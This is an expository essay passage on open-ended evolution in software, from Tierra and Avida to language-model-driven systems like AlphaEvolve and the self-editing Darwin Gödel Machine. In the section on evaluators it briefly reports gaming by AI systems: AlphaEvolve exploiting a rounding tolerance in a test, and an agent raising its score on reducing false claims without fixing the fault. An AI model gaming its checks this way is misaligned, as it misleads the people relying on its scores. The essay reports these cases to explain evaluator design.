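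Suppose every combination of chemicals is equally common. Selection can then efficiently find some simple rules, such as "respond only when all of these chemicals are present", but not others, such as "respond only when an odd number of these chemicals are present". With the odd-number rule, an organism that uses any wrong set of chemicals responds correctly exactly half the time, even if its set is wrong by only one chemical. Selection therefore can't favour nearly correct sets over other wrong ones, and the search is no better than blind guessing among 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets for 20 chemicals, or about 10³⁰ for 100.

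Valiant's theory explains precisely why variation and selection aren't enough unless the problem also rewards partial success. This fits Thompson's experience with his scores and the homeostat's difficulty when all its parts had to succeed at once. But the basic theory assumes a fixed ideal and a fixed list of conditions. It describes how fast evolution can approach a target, whereas unending novelty would require new targets to keep appearing.

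The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can also improve the variation on which selection acts. Genes switch one another on and off through links that mutations can strengthen or weaken. If selection has repeatedly favoured longer front and back legs together, it may also favour links that make both change together. A later mutation is then more likely to lengthen all four legs than to produce a lopsided animal. The mathematics resembles that of a neural network that strengthens connections between units active at the same time.

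Selection can't prepare for the future, yet organisms sometimes seem well placed to adapt to conditions they have never met. A neural network trained on past examples can do well on new ones that share their underlying pattern. Watson and Szathmáry suggest that evolution generalises in the same way, without foresight, when new environments resemble old ones in structure.

Their account explains how past selection could make useful new combinations of existing traits more likely. It explains less about how something arises that isn't a recombination of what came before, or why new problems to solve don't run out. A programmer who had mastered both theories could choose better ways to score and mutate Thompson's circuits, but still wouldn't know how to make them go on to new tasks after generation 4,100.

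## Has evolution in software produced lasting novelty?

Thompson's chip stopped improving once its circuit did the task he had set. Most evolution in software ends this way because people usually set it up to solve one problem. Since about 1990, researchers in *artificial life*, the study of life-like processes through software, robots and synthetic chemistry, have tried to build systems in which evolution keeps going. Several of these systems have produced forms that nobody planned, but it is much less clear whether any of them would keep producing new ones.

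### Evolving towards a score

Thompson's method was an *evolutionary algorithm*, which improves a set of candidate solutions by variation and selection. When the candidates are programs or formulas, computer scientists call it *genetic programming*. For example, the task might be to find a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12.

1. The computer generates a population of random formulas, including x + x and x × x.
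2. It scores each one. The formula x + x gives 2, 4 and 6, so its errors add up to 8. The formula x × x gives 1, 4 and 9, so its errors add up to 6.
3. It discards the worst formulas and picks parents from the rest, favouring those with smaller errors.
4. It makes new formulas by changing a symbol at random, or by putting a piece of one parent into another. Putting x × x in place of the first x in x + x gives x × x + x.
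5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a formula is good enough or time runs out. Here x × x + x has no error at all, so the search is over.

A separate program copies, changes and scores the formulas. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) points out that letting the rules of mutation evolve too makes the search more efficient. But the score still represents what an outside user wants.

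### Programs that copy themselves

The ecologist Thomas Ray thought that a preset score made lasting novelty impossible. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that selection by a designer's criteria can never be as creative as natural selection. His system, Tierra, has no score. Its programs copy themselves, and any change that helps a program leave more copies tends to spread.

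Tierra is a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Its programs need memory and processor time, much as organisms need space and energy. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, mostly old ones and those that have made many errors. The system also flips bits at random, most often during copying. In ordinary machine code almost any random change breaks a program, so Ray designed a language that tolerates such changes better. It has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching nearby for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address.

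Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions by hand. It measures its own length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there. He put a single copy into the empty memory, which its descendants soon filled. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which his laptop ran in less than an hour.

1. A mutation changed the marker at the start of a program's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program.
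2. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and copied only those 45 into its offspring.
3. The offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra allows programs to run each other's code, though not to overwrite it, so the offspring found a neighbour's routine and used that.

The parasite competed well because it had much less code to copy than its host. Then hosts of 79 instructions appeared that resisted it, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that got past their resistance. Ray's notes on *immunity* describe hosts and parasites gaining the advantage in turn as each adapts to the other. Some hosts became *hyper-parasites*. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor and made it copy them instead. After the hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, followed by cheats that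 exploited the groups.

Ray had designed none of these relationships, and he described the result as open-ended evolution. In longer runs, however, the burst of new strategies gave way to smaller adjustments, many of which only made programs shorter or faster.

### Rewarding the steps on the way

Each of Tierra's parasites was only a few mutations away from a program that already worked. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested whether software could evolve a function that needs many parts. They used Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves and earn extra processor time by performing logic functions.

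The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, nand, performs logic, and EQU needs at least five nand operations. Eight simpler functions need between one and four. The reward doubled with each nand required, so the easiest functions made a program run twice as fast and EQU made it run 32 times as fast.

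Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the nine functions. Each population ran for about 16,000 generations, where one generation is the time the original program took to copy itself.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
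| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed because selection didn't preserve the simpler functions from which EQU evolved in other populations. They failed even though they produced more candidates, about 21.5 million different programs each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. In one population studied closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

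Fitness didn't rise at every step toward EQU. In the same population, the last mutation before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the team reversed that mutation in the program that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU.

Avida also had a built-in end point. The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions runs about 34 million times as fast as one that performs none, but Avida rewards no other functions. In the population the team studied, the winning line performed all nine by step 306 of 344, and could then improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

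### Whose knowledge was it?

In chapter 7 of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch doubts that artificial evolution has created any knowledge. He imagines a student who evolves a program to make a robot walk. The student chooses a robot with suitable legs and invents a language of movements in which small changes slightly alter the walk. If the robot walks better, the improvement may come from what the student built into the language. Deutsch proposes a test that removes the student's help.

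1. Take a robot that already does some practical job and can walk.
2. Replace its program with random numbers, and keep its existing processor and instruction set.
3. Use only the kinds of copying error that such processors make anyway, as often as you like.
4. Run as many simulations of this evolving system as you like.

Deutsch will accept that he was wrong if the robot ever walks better than it did with its original program, and more so if it then keeps improving.

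Avida would meet almost none of the requirements for this test. Its designers wrote a language that tolerates mutations, included a logic instruction, wrote the first self-copying program by hand and chose which functions to reward. The result of 0 out of 50 shows how much the rewards for simpler functions mattered.

But those rewards specified only which outputs were worth producing, not how to produce them. The 23 successful populations took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, and they used different combinations of instructions. The team had written its own 19-instruction EQU program but had not put it into the system. So the knowledge of how to compute EQU evolved in Avida, while people supplied the knowledge that EQU and the simpler functions were worth computing.

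Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck". They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that their experiment confirmed this. That is a good answer to their question of whether complex features can evolve by natural selection. It doesn't fully answer Deutsch, because they chose which steps to reward, and nobody does that in nature.

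Failure in Deutsch's test would prove little, though success would be far more informative. Almost every random program would leave the robot motionless, so selection would have no differences to act on. Thompson's early scores had the same problem. A robot that never walked might therefore show only that the starting point was hopeless.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues came closer to Deutsch's conditions in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 random strings of 64 bytes each, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as a single program that could rewrite itself, and separated them. They did not score the strings or write an ancestor by hand, yet self-copying programs took over in about 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. Self-copying programs also arose in the instruction set of the Z80, a commercial processor from the 1970s that was not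 designed for evolution. None appeared in another very simple language, although self-copying was possible in it.

This is good evidence that replication can begin without a designer programming it. It doesn't pass Deutsch's test, because copying is a special case. A string that copies itself spreads without anyone rewarding it, which isn't true of a program that makes a robot walk. The team saw further changes after the first replicators appeared, but didn't show that new functions would keep appearing.

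### What counts as lasting

*Open-ended evolution* keeps producing new adaptive forms without settling into a fixed set. Researchers roughly agree on this idea but not on how to define it precisely. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is no full consensus, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) considers none of the existing definitions rigorous.

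Wolfgang Banzhaf and others proposed a definition of novelty based on how a scientist would have to describe the system. Abramsky and colleagues restate its three levels.

- *Variation* is a change that the existing model already allows. In a chemical system, molecules move and react, and the equations for them stay the same.
- *Innovation* changes the model. For example, a new reaction appears, and the scientist has to add an equation.
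- *Transformation* changes the language in which the scientist writes the model. If the molecules formed cells that competed with each other, equations for concentrations would no longer be enough, and the scientist would need new concepts.

A system is open-ended on this definition if it keeps producing innovations and transformations. But how a change is classified depends on the model used to describe the system. Someone who described Tierra as a population of self-copying programs would have to change the model when parasites appeared, so the parasite would be an innovation. Someone who described it as strings drawn from 32 possible instructions in a shared memory would call the same parasite a variation. *TerraLingua* (2026) similarly objects that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, though an open-ended system may change in ways they didn't foresee.

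In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard developed a way to measure whether evolution is still producing adaptations. Their method does not require judgments about levels.

1. Choose the components to follow, such as genotypes, and give each one a counter.
2. Add 1 to a component's counter for every time step in which it is present. The total is its *activity*.
3. Run a "shadow" version of the system with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but choose at random which individuals reproduce and die. This shows how much activity luck alone can produce.
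4. Count a component as adaptive once its activity exceeds the level that components in the shadow rarely reach.

If new components keep crossing this threshold, and diversity or average activity keeps growing, evolution counts as unbounded. In 1998 Bedau, Packard and Emily Snyder reported that the fossil record met this standard and the artificial systems they tested did not. Three years later Alastair Channon reported that Geb, his world of competing simulated creatures, met it. His result exposed a limitation of the measure, because a system can keep gaining successful components without any of them becoming more complex.

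### Is there too little computing power?

Artificial evolution may level off because researchers haven't run it for long enough or on a large enough scale. An Avida population went through about 12 million programs, while Lenski's team tested trillions of cells when it replayed the evolution of citrate use. The bacteria may simply have had more chances. But extra computing power can't help when there is nothing left to find, as when an Avida program already performs all nine functions.

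In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) studied systems designed not to run out of possibilities. In their latest version, occupied cells on a grid form connected clumps. The program picks two occupied cells at random, scores the clumps they belong to and copies the higher-scoring clump over the other, with mutations. The score comes from a *hash function*, a formula that turns a pattern of any size into an arbitrary-looking number. Larger clumps can have far more patterns, so there is always a chance that a larger one will score higher.

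They ran this system for 20,000 steps on grids of different sizes. On grids up to 300 cells wide, clumps stayed at two or three cells on average, but in the small grids the number of different patterns that had ever been copied kept rising, with no clear sign of levelling off. This is weaker evidence of lasting novelty than it seems, because the original version has 1,000 types of cell, which allow 4 million different two-cell patterns. The count could rise for a very long time without any larger patterns appearing.

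On grids 320 to 400 cells wide, at least half of the runs at each size tested instead produced a single clump that grew to fill about 65% of the grid, crowding out most of the others. Larger clumps contain more cells, so the program picks them more often, and they get more chances to be copied. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined the opposite edges of the grid, so that copies were no longer cut off at a border, the same thing happened in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids.

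### Is the fixed goal the problem?

In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that rewarding progress toward a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. When they scored each robot by how close it came to the exit, evolution favoured robots that ended up in dead ends near it. Their alternative, *novelty search*, did not use the distance to the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new. It scored each robot by the average distance from its end point to the nearest ones in an archive of earlier end points. In a difficult maze, robots reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs with novelty search, compared with 3 of 40 when scored by distance to the exit.

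Novelty search worked partly because the maze's walls limited where the robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could always reach a new place by wandering farther away, and the method rarely found the goal. Rewarding novelty produces useful results only if the environment restricts which new behaviors are possible.

In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Petri Dish NCA, a system like the neural cellular automaton that regrew a lizard, except that several networks compete for territory on the same grid. The team ran 30 such worlds for 500 rounds. Every five rounds, the program replaced roughly the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring worlds. A world scored well if it behaved differently from earlier worlds in an archive and if its appearance, as measured by an image-recognition network, differed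 from that of the other current worlds. The worlds produced spirals, travelling clusters and groups that threw off smaller groups.

The average score fell at first and then rose steadily until the end. But selection acted on this score, so its rise isn't independent evidence of lasting novelty. The archive also discards its oldest entries, so a discarded pattern could return and count as new. Berdica and colleagues also used a measure of complexity that played no part in selection and is low for both uniform and random patterns. It averaged about 0.21, and they describe the worlds as having reached a stable state rather than one of growing complexity.

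Other researchers have removed the score altogether. In *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), programs survive by staying within limits on energy and resources. Sharma ran 12 populations for 10,000 generations while gradually withdrawing the usual score. Evolution stayed active in seven of them, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. The complexity of the resulting forms levelled off in all seven, as measured by how well a computer could compress a description of them.

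Genesis still relies on a good deal of guidance. One mechanism adjusts the limits so that 70–90% of the population can survive, and another brings back stored genotypes when novelty falls too low. Without either, over 90% of runs failed. So even the seven successes depended on a designer's rule for keeping the population varied.

Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) used neither a score nor a rule of that kind in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*. Each cell in their grid has its own tiny neural network and sometimes replaces it with a mutated copy of a living neighbour's. They tested 24 combinations of settings, running each five times for 1,000 generations. In 20 of the combinations, life lasted to the end of all five runs. When cells had limited lifespans, new genotypes generally kept appearing. In one case where cells could live indefinitely, the grid filled up, and the number of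 different genotypes rose and then fell.

Jain and colleagues call this drift, not adaptation, and don't claim to have met any formal standard of open-endedness. A network only has to keep its cell alive, so most differences between networks need not be improvements. The researchers rounded each cell's state to the nearest tenth, which left at most 11 types, so their measure of visible diversity couldn't have grown indefinitely.

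### Is the world too simple?

Removing the goal from a simulation doesn't create new problems for its organisms to solve. Organisms can create opportunities for one another. Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria released compounds that other bacteria could eat, and Tierra's hosts made parasites possible. If a simulated world offers few such opportunities, its organisms may exhaust them quickly.

POET, a system that Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, generates the problems it solves. It evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate controller for each course. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing controllers, and it moves controllers between courses when they do better elsewhere. Controllers built on abilities learned on other courses to solve some very difficult courses that the team could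 not solve by training on them directly.

Sharma tested whether programs in Genesis would create opportunities by changing their surroundings. The programs could release a chemical that outlasted them. In ten runs of 50,000 generations the chemical worked normally, and in ten control runs the programs incurred the penalty for releasing it but no chemical appeared. Their behaviour was equally complex in both groups. Sharma concludes that changing the environment isn't enough to restart growth in complexity. But the programs' behaviour never responded to the chemical, so the experiment provides little evidence about organisms that do adapt to the changes they cause.

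Hash Chemistry gave a more encouraging result. In separate runs of 2,000 steps, Horiguchi and Sayama made some contests depend on the particular pair of clumps instead of on each clump's own score. A could then beat B, and B could beat C, while C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The greatest number of different patterns evolved when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, clumps stayed small. Relationships between organisms can help evolution keep producing new patterns, but adding more of them doesn't always help.

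### Is the language too limited?

POET described each course with a few numbers that set the size of gaps, stumps and other obstacles, which limited the kinds of course it could discover. In 2020 the team released an enhanced version in which small neural networks could generate terrain of almost any shape. The number of new courses that the original version both created and solved levelled off, while the number for the enhanced version was still rising when the runs ended. This is some of the best evidence that a fixed representation can limit evolution. However, the enhanced version still produces only terrain for the same two-legged body to walk on.

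Abramsky and colleagues think that open-ended systems need languages that can change while they run. Most programming languages prevent this, because engineers can't predict or control code that rewrites itself. More recently, researchers have loosened fixed schemes by letting a language model propose the changes. Ray, however, had given a reason to think a fixed language could be enough. Instruction sets much like Tierra's can express any computation, so in principle they place no limit on complexity. This shows that suitable programs exist, but not that selection can reach them through a series of useful steps.

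Sharma suggests that fixed physics may stop Genesis from growing more complex, and plans to let the laws of its worlds evolve. None of the published experiments tests this, and life on Earth counts against it. The laws of physics haven't changed during life's history, and the genetic code has hardly changed in billions of years, yet new forms have kept appearing. Deutsch suggests that the code became fixed only after it had gained an enormous range, and that nobody yet understands what gave it that range.

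Organisms may also extend what evolution can do without any change to the underlying code. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* describes Howard Pattee and Hiroki Sayama's view that evolution creates mechanisms, such as human language, that make later evolution more open-ended. If they are right, a program with fixed basic rules could produce lasting novelty as long as its inhabitants could evolve new ways to store and vary information. Genesis, Hash Chemistry and the two 2026 cellular automata have not yet produced such a mechanism.

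## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

Ray had to give Tierra a special language because random changes usually break ordinary code. A language model can often change code in languages such as Python without breaking it, because it learned from a lot of working code. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models in place of random mutation, and some of the resulting programs have beaten the best that people had found.

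### How the loop works

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and an evaluator, which the user usually writes, as the fitness function. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

1. A person supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. The starting program can be very crude.
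2. The system picks a parent from its stored programs, along with a few others that may offer ideas.
3. It sends these to a language model with their scores and test results. The model replies with a change, in the form of lines to remove and lines to put in their place.
4. The system makes the change and runs the new program on easy tests, then on harder ones if it does well.
5. It stores promising programs with their scores. To avoid filling up with near-copies of the current best, it also keeps good programs of other kinds.

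Random mutations are made without regard to why a program failed, whereas a language model can use the test results and a good deal of human know-how to choose its changes. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the model is improving a program that trains a neural network to recognise images. It proposes a larger network, to capture more complex features, and a penalty on large weights, to help the network recognise images it wasn't trained on.

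Searches seem to need fewer attempts when a language model proposes informed edits. Thompson's experiment tested about 200,000 circuits, and each Avida population went through about 12 million programs. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. But these tasks were very different, and the figures don't count the human text the models had already learned from.

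Know-how can also narrow a search. Most engineers designing a circuit to tell two tones apart would want a clock, and a model trained on their writing would probably propose one too. It seems unlikely to propose a circuit like Thompson's, in which unconnected cells affect the timing. AlphaEvolve has several ways to keep its suggestions varied. It can randomly reword its requests, and it can score programs on several measures, so the examples it gives the model are good in different ways.

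### A faster way to multiply matrices

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught at school needs eight multiplications to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the school method.

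For 56 years, nobody found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications that worked for ordinary numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds of the new method take about 10% fewer multiplications than the old one (48⁵ compared with 49⁵). The practical gain may be smaller or absent because the new method uses complex numbers, which take longer to multiply.

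AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for methods of multiplying matrices, not the methods themselves. The starting program used ordinary gradient descent. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starting points, then recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact. Over 15 successive changes, the model's additions included random noise to help the program explore and a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix. For 3 × 3 matrices it only matched the best known count of 23 multiplications, and nobody knows whether fewer are possible.

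Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, mostly ones that involve finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the answers it matched may already be the best possible.

Some of the improvements were tiny. One problem, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known limit, as a fraction of n, from 0.380926 to 0.380924. It also found a way to fit 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than before.

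### A coding agent that edits itself

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the language model it uses, but it doesn't evolve its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the new agent's changes are tested instead.

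The system began with one agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from the agents stored so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own attempts at the test tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code. The system kept any new agent that could still edit code, even if its score had fallen. The language model's weights never changed.

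The agents worked on two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains reported faults to fix in real software projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, after switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
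| SWE-bench, after switching to o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The last four rows show that the agents' improvements carried over to a different model or benchmark, though the agent evolved on Polyglot improved only a little on SWE-bench. Some of the gain during evolution probably came from luck or overfitting to particular tasks. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during evolution, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark.

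Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so the evolved agents never used their improvements to make further ones. Scores rose early on but soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a single bad edit made later progress harder. The full system did better than both. In the lineage that led to its best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents, much as fitness fell just before EQU appeared in Avida. Without an archive that kept weaker agents, the system might have lost that lineage.

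### Better ways to choose and edit agents

Later systems have changed how the loop picks parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by its descendants' results. Suppose agent A solved 7 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 8 of 40, while agent B solved 5 of 10 and its descendants solved 28 of 40. A has the better individual score, but its family, including A, solved 30% of its tasks, while B's solved 66%. The system draws a random number for each family, usually close to the family's success rate, and picks the family with the highest number. It therefore usually picks B's family, but a family with few results still has a chance.

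*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this rule but changed the evidence used for each edit. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines base an edit on one agent's attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparisons should help. In the model, an agent solves a task only if every feature the task needs is working. If a failed task needs five features and one is faulty, an editor who picks one of the five has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If a second task failed because of the same fault and shares only two features with the first, the editor can choose between those two, and the chance rises to 50%. In their simulations, comparisons speed up evolution, but the simulations assume that comparisons make a successful repair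 more likely. The results from real agents are better evidence. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%.

Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, compare records from the whole population of agents. In one run of an earlier method, the agents together solved 9 more of 60 tasks than the best agent did alone. On one SWE-bench task, 6 of 17 recorded attempts succeeded and 10 ended with no change to the code. In response, their system added a check for an empty answer before the agent finished. With the same models and starting agent, it solved 72.1% of SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 68.9% and 90.8% for the earlier method. It also did better on tasks not used during evolution, though the team ran each method only two or three times.

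These scores are far higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but much of the difference comes from stronger language models. The Mendel Gödel Machine's first agent already solved about half of the Polyglot tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it chooses parents or keeps its archive. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, lets agents edit more of the process, including the procedure they use to modify agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to evolve programs that solve optimisation problems. One agent edits the programs, and another edits the instructions for both agents. Starting from a naive template, the system produced programs that outperformed human-designed ones on three kinds of problem.

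### Populations without a fixed target

All of these systems work towards a fixed score, like most earlier evolution in software. Language models can also be used in evolution where the target changes. In Core War, a 1980s game that helped to inspire Tierra, programs share a simulated memory and try to make each other crash. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, used a language model to evolve such programs. In each round, a new program had to beat the winners of all earlier rounds, so the test grew harder without anyone rewriting it.

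Over many rounds, the programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, because the changing opponents led them towards one good general strategy instead of an ever-growing variety.

*TerraLingua* puts agents driven by language models on a grid without setting a target. The agents must gather energy to live, can reproduce, and have limited lifespans. They can write texts that remain after they die. Since the models' weights don't change, a population can build up knowledge only through these texts. The agents developed norms of cooperation, divided up work and tried to set up governments. Later agents built on earlier texts, producing branching families of texts.

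This partly answers the complaint that artificial worlds use languages too limited for lasting novelty, because the agents can write down any convention. But the models had learned about cooperation and government from human writing, so the appearance of these things in a simulation is weak evidence that they originated there. Another language model also identified and described the new behaviour, and it may have too readily classified that behaviour as familiar human institutions.

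### Where does the novelty come from?

The model's training matters. AlphaEvolve does better with stronger language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents gained more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Nobody wrote these features for the agents, but human developers already used similar ones.

Training isn't enough by itself, though. The AlphaEvolve team tested versions with parts removed on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. One version always gave the model the original program instead of letting it build on earlier results, another left the background information out of the request, and a third used only a small model. All did worse than the full system. The search therefore adds something that repeatedly asking the model for a better program doesn't. The search also doesn't depend on one company's models.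 *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

The evaluator contributes information too. The matrix multiplication evaluator contained no method with 48 multiplications, but it could identify which programs were getting closer to one.

These systems can do more than repeat known answers, since nobody knew the 48-multiplication method before one of them found it. AlphaEvolve's search program is probably a new combination of familiar parts, because adding noise and penalties are standard techniques. Some people object that such systems only recombine what people already knew, but that is a weak reason not to call the result new, since Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria also owed their new ability to existing parts.

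It can be hard to tell whether a language model's answer is new, as work on the unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of these problems, but it had found published solutions that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of the problems, hadn't known about. In January 2026, AI systems produced a proof for number 728 on the list with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that people had found similar results with similar proofs in earlier work, but not the same result. These systems did not evolve a population of programs, but the case suggests that a language model can reach an answer that isn't in its training text, at least when the answer is close to known work.

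None of this amounts to novelty without end. In each case, people had already stated the problem and could recognise a solution.

### What the evaluator leaves to people

Muendel essentially argued that people must still supply the test a machine uses to judge its guesses. Novikov and colleagues largely agree about their own system, AlphaEvolve. They say a person defines what to achieve and AlphaEvolve works out how. It needs an automatic score, so it cannot take on tasks that require experiments by hand.

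Writing the score can be much of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Tao, who used AlphaEvolve on many mathematical problems, described how it exploited one carelessly written test. The task was to place points so that certain distances between them were equal. The test allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, where the distances were small enough to count as equal.

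Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce false claims by language models. One agent raised its score without fixing the fault.

The difficulty is older than language models. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could change its own rules for solving problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Yu and colleagues' system can rewrite its own instructions, but its standard score measures how much of the distance to the best possible answer a program has covered, so people must know the best answer to each test problem beforehand.

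A language model could also judge the variations. AlphaEvolve can already use one to judge qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. But the judging model may share the proposing model's weaknesses, just as a model often misses errors in its own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. POET did this with obstacle courses, though people still decided what counted as a useful course.

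*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example of how tests can mislead even when every answer is correct. Suppose a teacher has a rule about the last three binary digits of a number, and a learner tries to work out the rule from the test answers.

| Number | Last three digits | Teacher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 |

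The rule might be "add the last two digits and answer 1 if the sum is odd" or "repeat the first of the three digits". Both rules pass all three tests, but they give different answers for the number 1. The third test added nothing, because its answer follows from the first two answers for every rule of the kind Lu considers. Testing the number 1 instead would have shown which rule was right.

In this example, it is easy to prove which questions are enough. Lu shows that no program can do this in general. No program can take any two programs that always answer 0 or 1 and produce a finite list of tests that is certain to reveal a difference between them if there is one. People can still design sufficient tests for particular problems.

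### What self-improvement cannot add

Lu proves that a program can't escape one limit of its original design, even if it can rewrite the part of itself that makes improvements. The proof applies to problems with exact yes-or-no answers, such as whether a number is prime. A program solves such a problem if it always stops with the right answer, however long it takes.

1. Write down the system's complete state at one moment, including its solver, its memory, its evaluator and the part that makes improvements.
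2. Assume that some computable rule turns each state into the next. The rule may use outside resources, such as a database, as long as the analysis counts them.
3. A single ordinary program with the same resources can then follow the system from state to state, through every rewriting, and give the same final answer.
4. So the self-improving system can solve only problems that some ordinary program with those resources could already solve.

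For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A system with only computable resources cannot learn to do this either, however often it rewrites itself. Training on a fixed set of examples doesn't help, because an ordinary program could include those examples. New experiments or answers from people might help, but Lu counts them as additional resources.

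The limit applies only to a system that must finish and give a final answer. Suppose a system guesses that a program will never stop, and changes its answer if the program does stop. For every program, it will settle on the right answer after at most one change. But while a program is still running, nobody can tell whether the current answer is final.

Lu's theorem doesn't limit practical improvement. It doesn't account for time or memory, so a system could become a million times faster and still solve only the problems it could already solve in principle. It also doesn't cover approximate answers, which are enough for most of what people and animals do. The theorem would support the strong argument only if living things did something that no program can do, and it gives no reason to think they do.

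## Is the self-production of organisms beyond any program?

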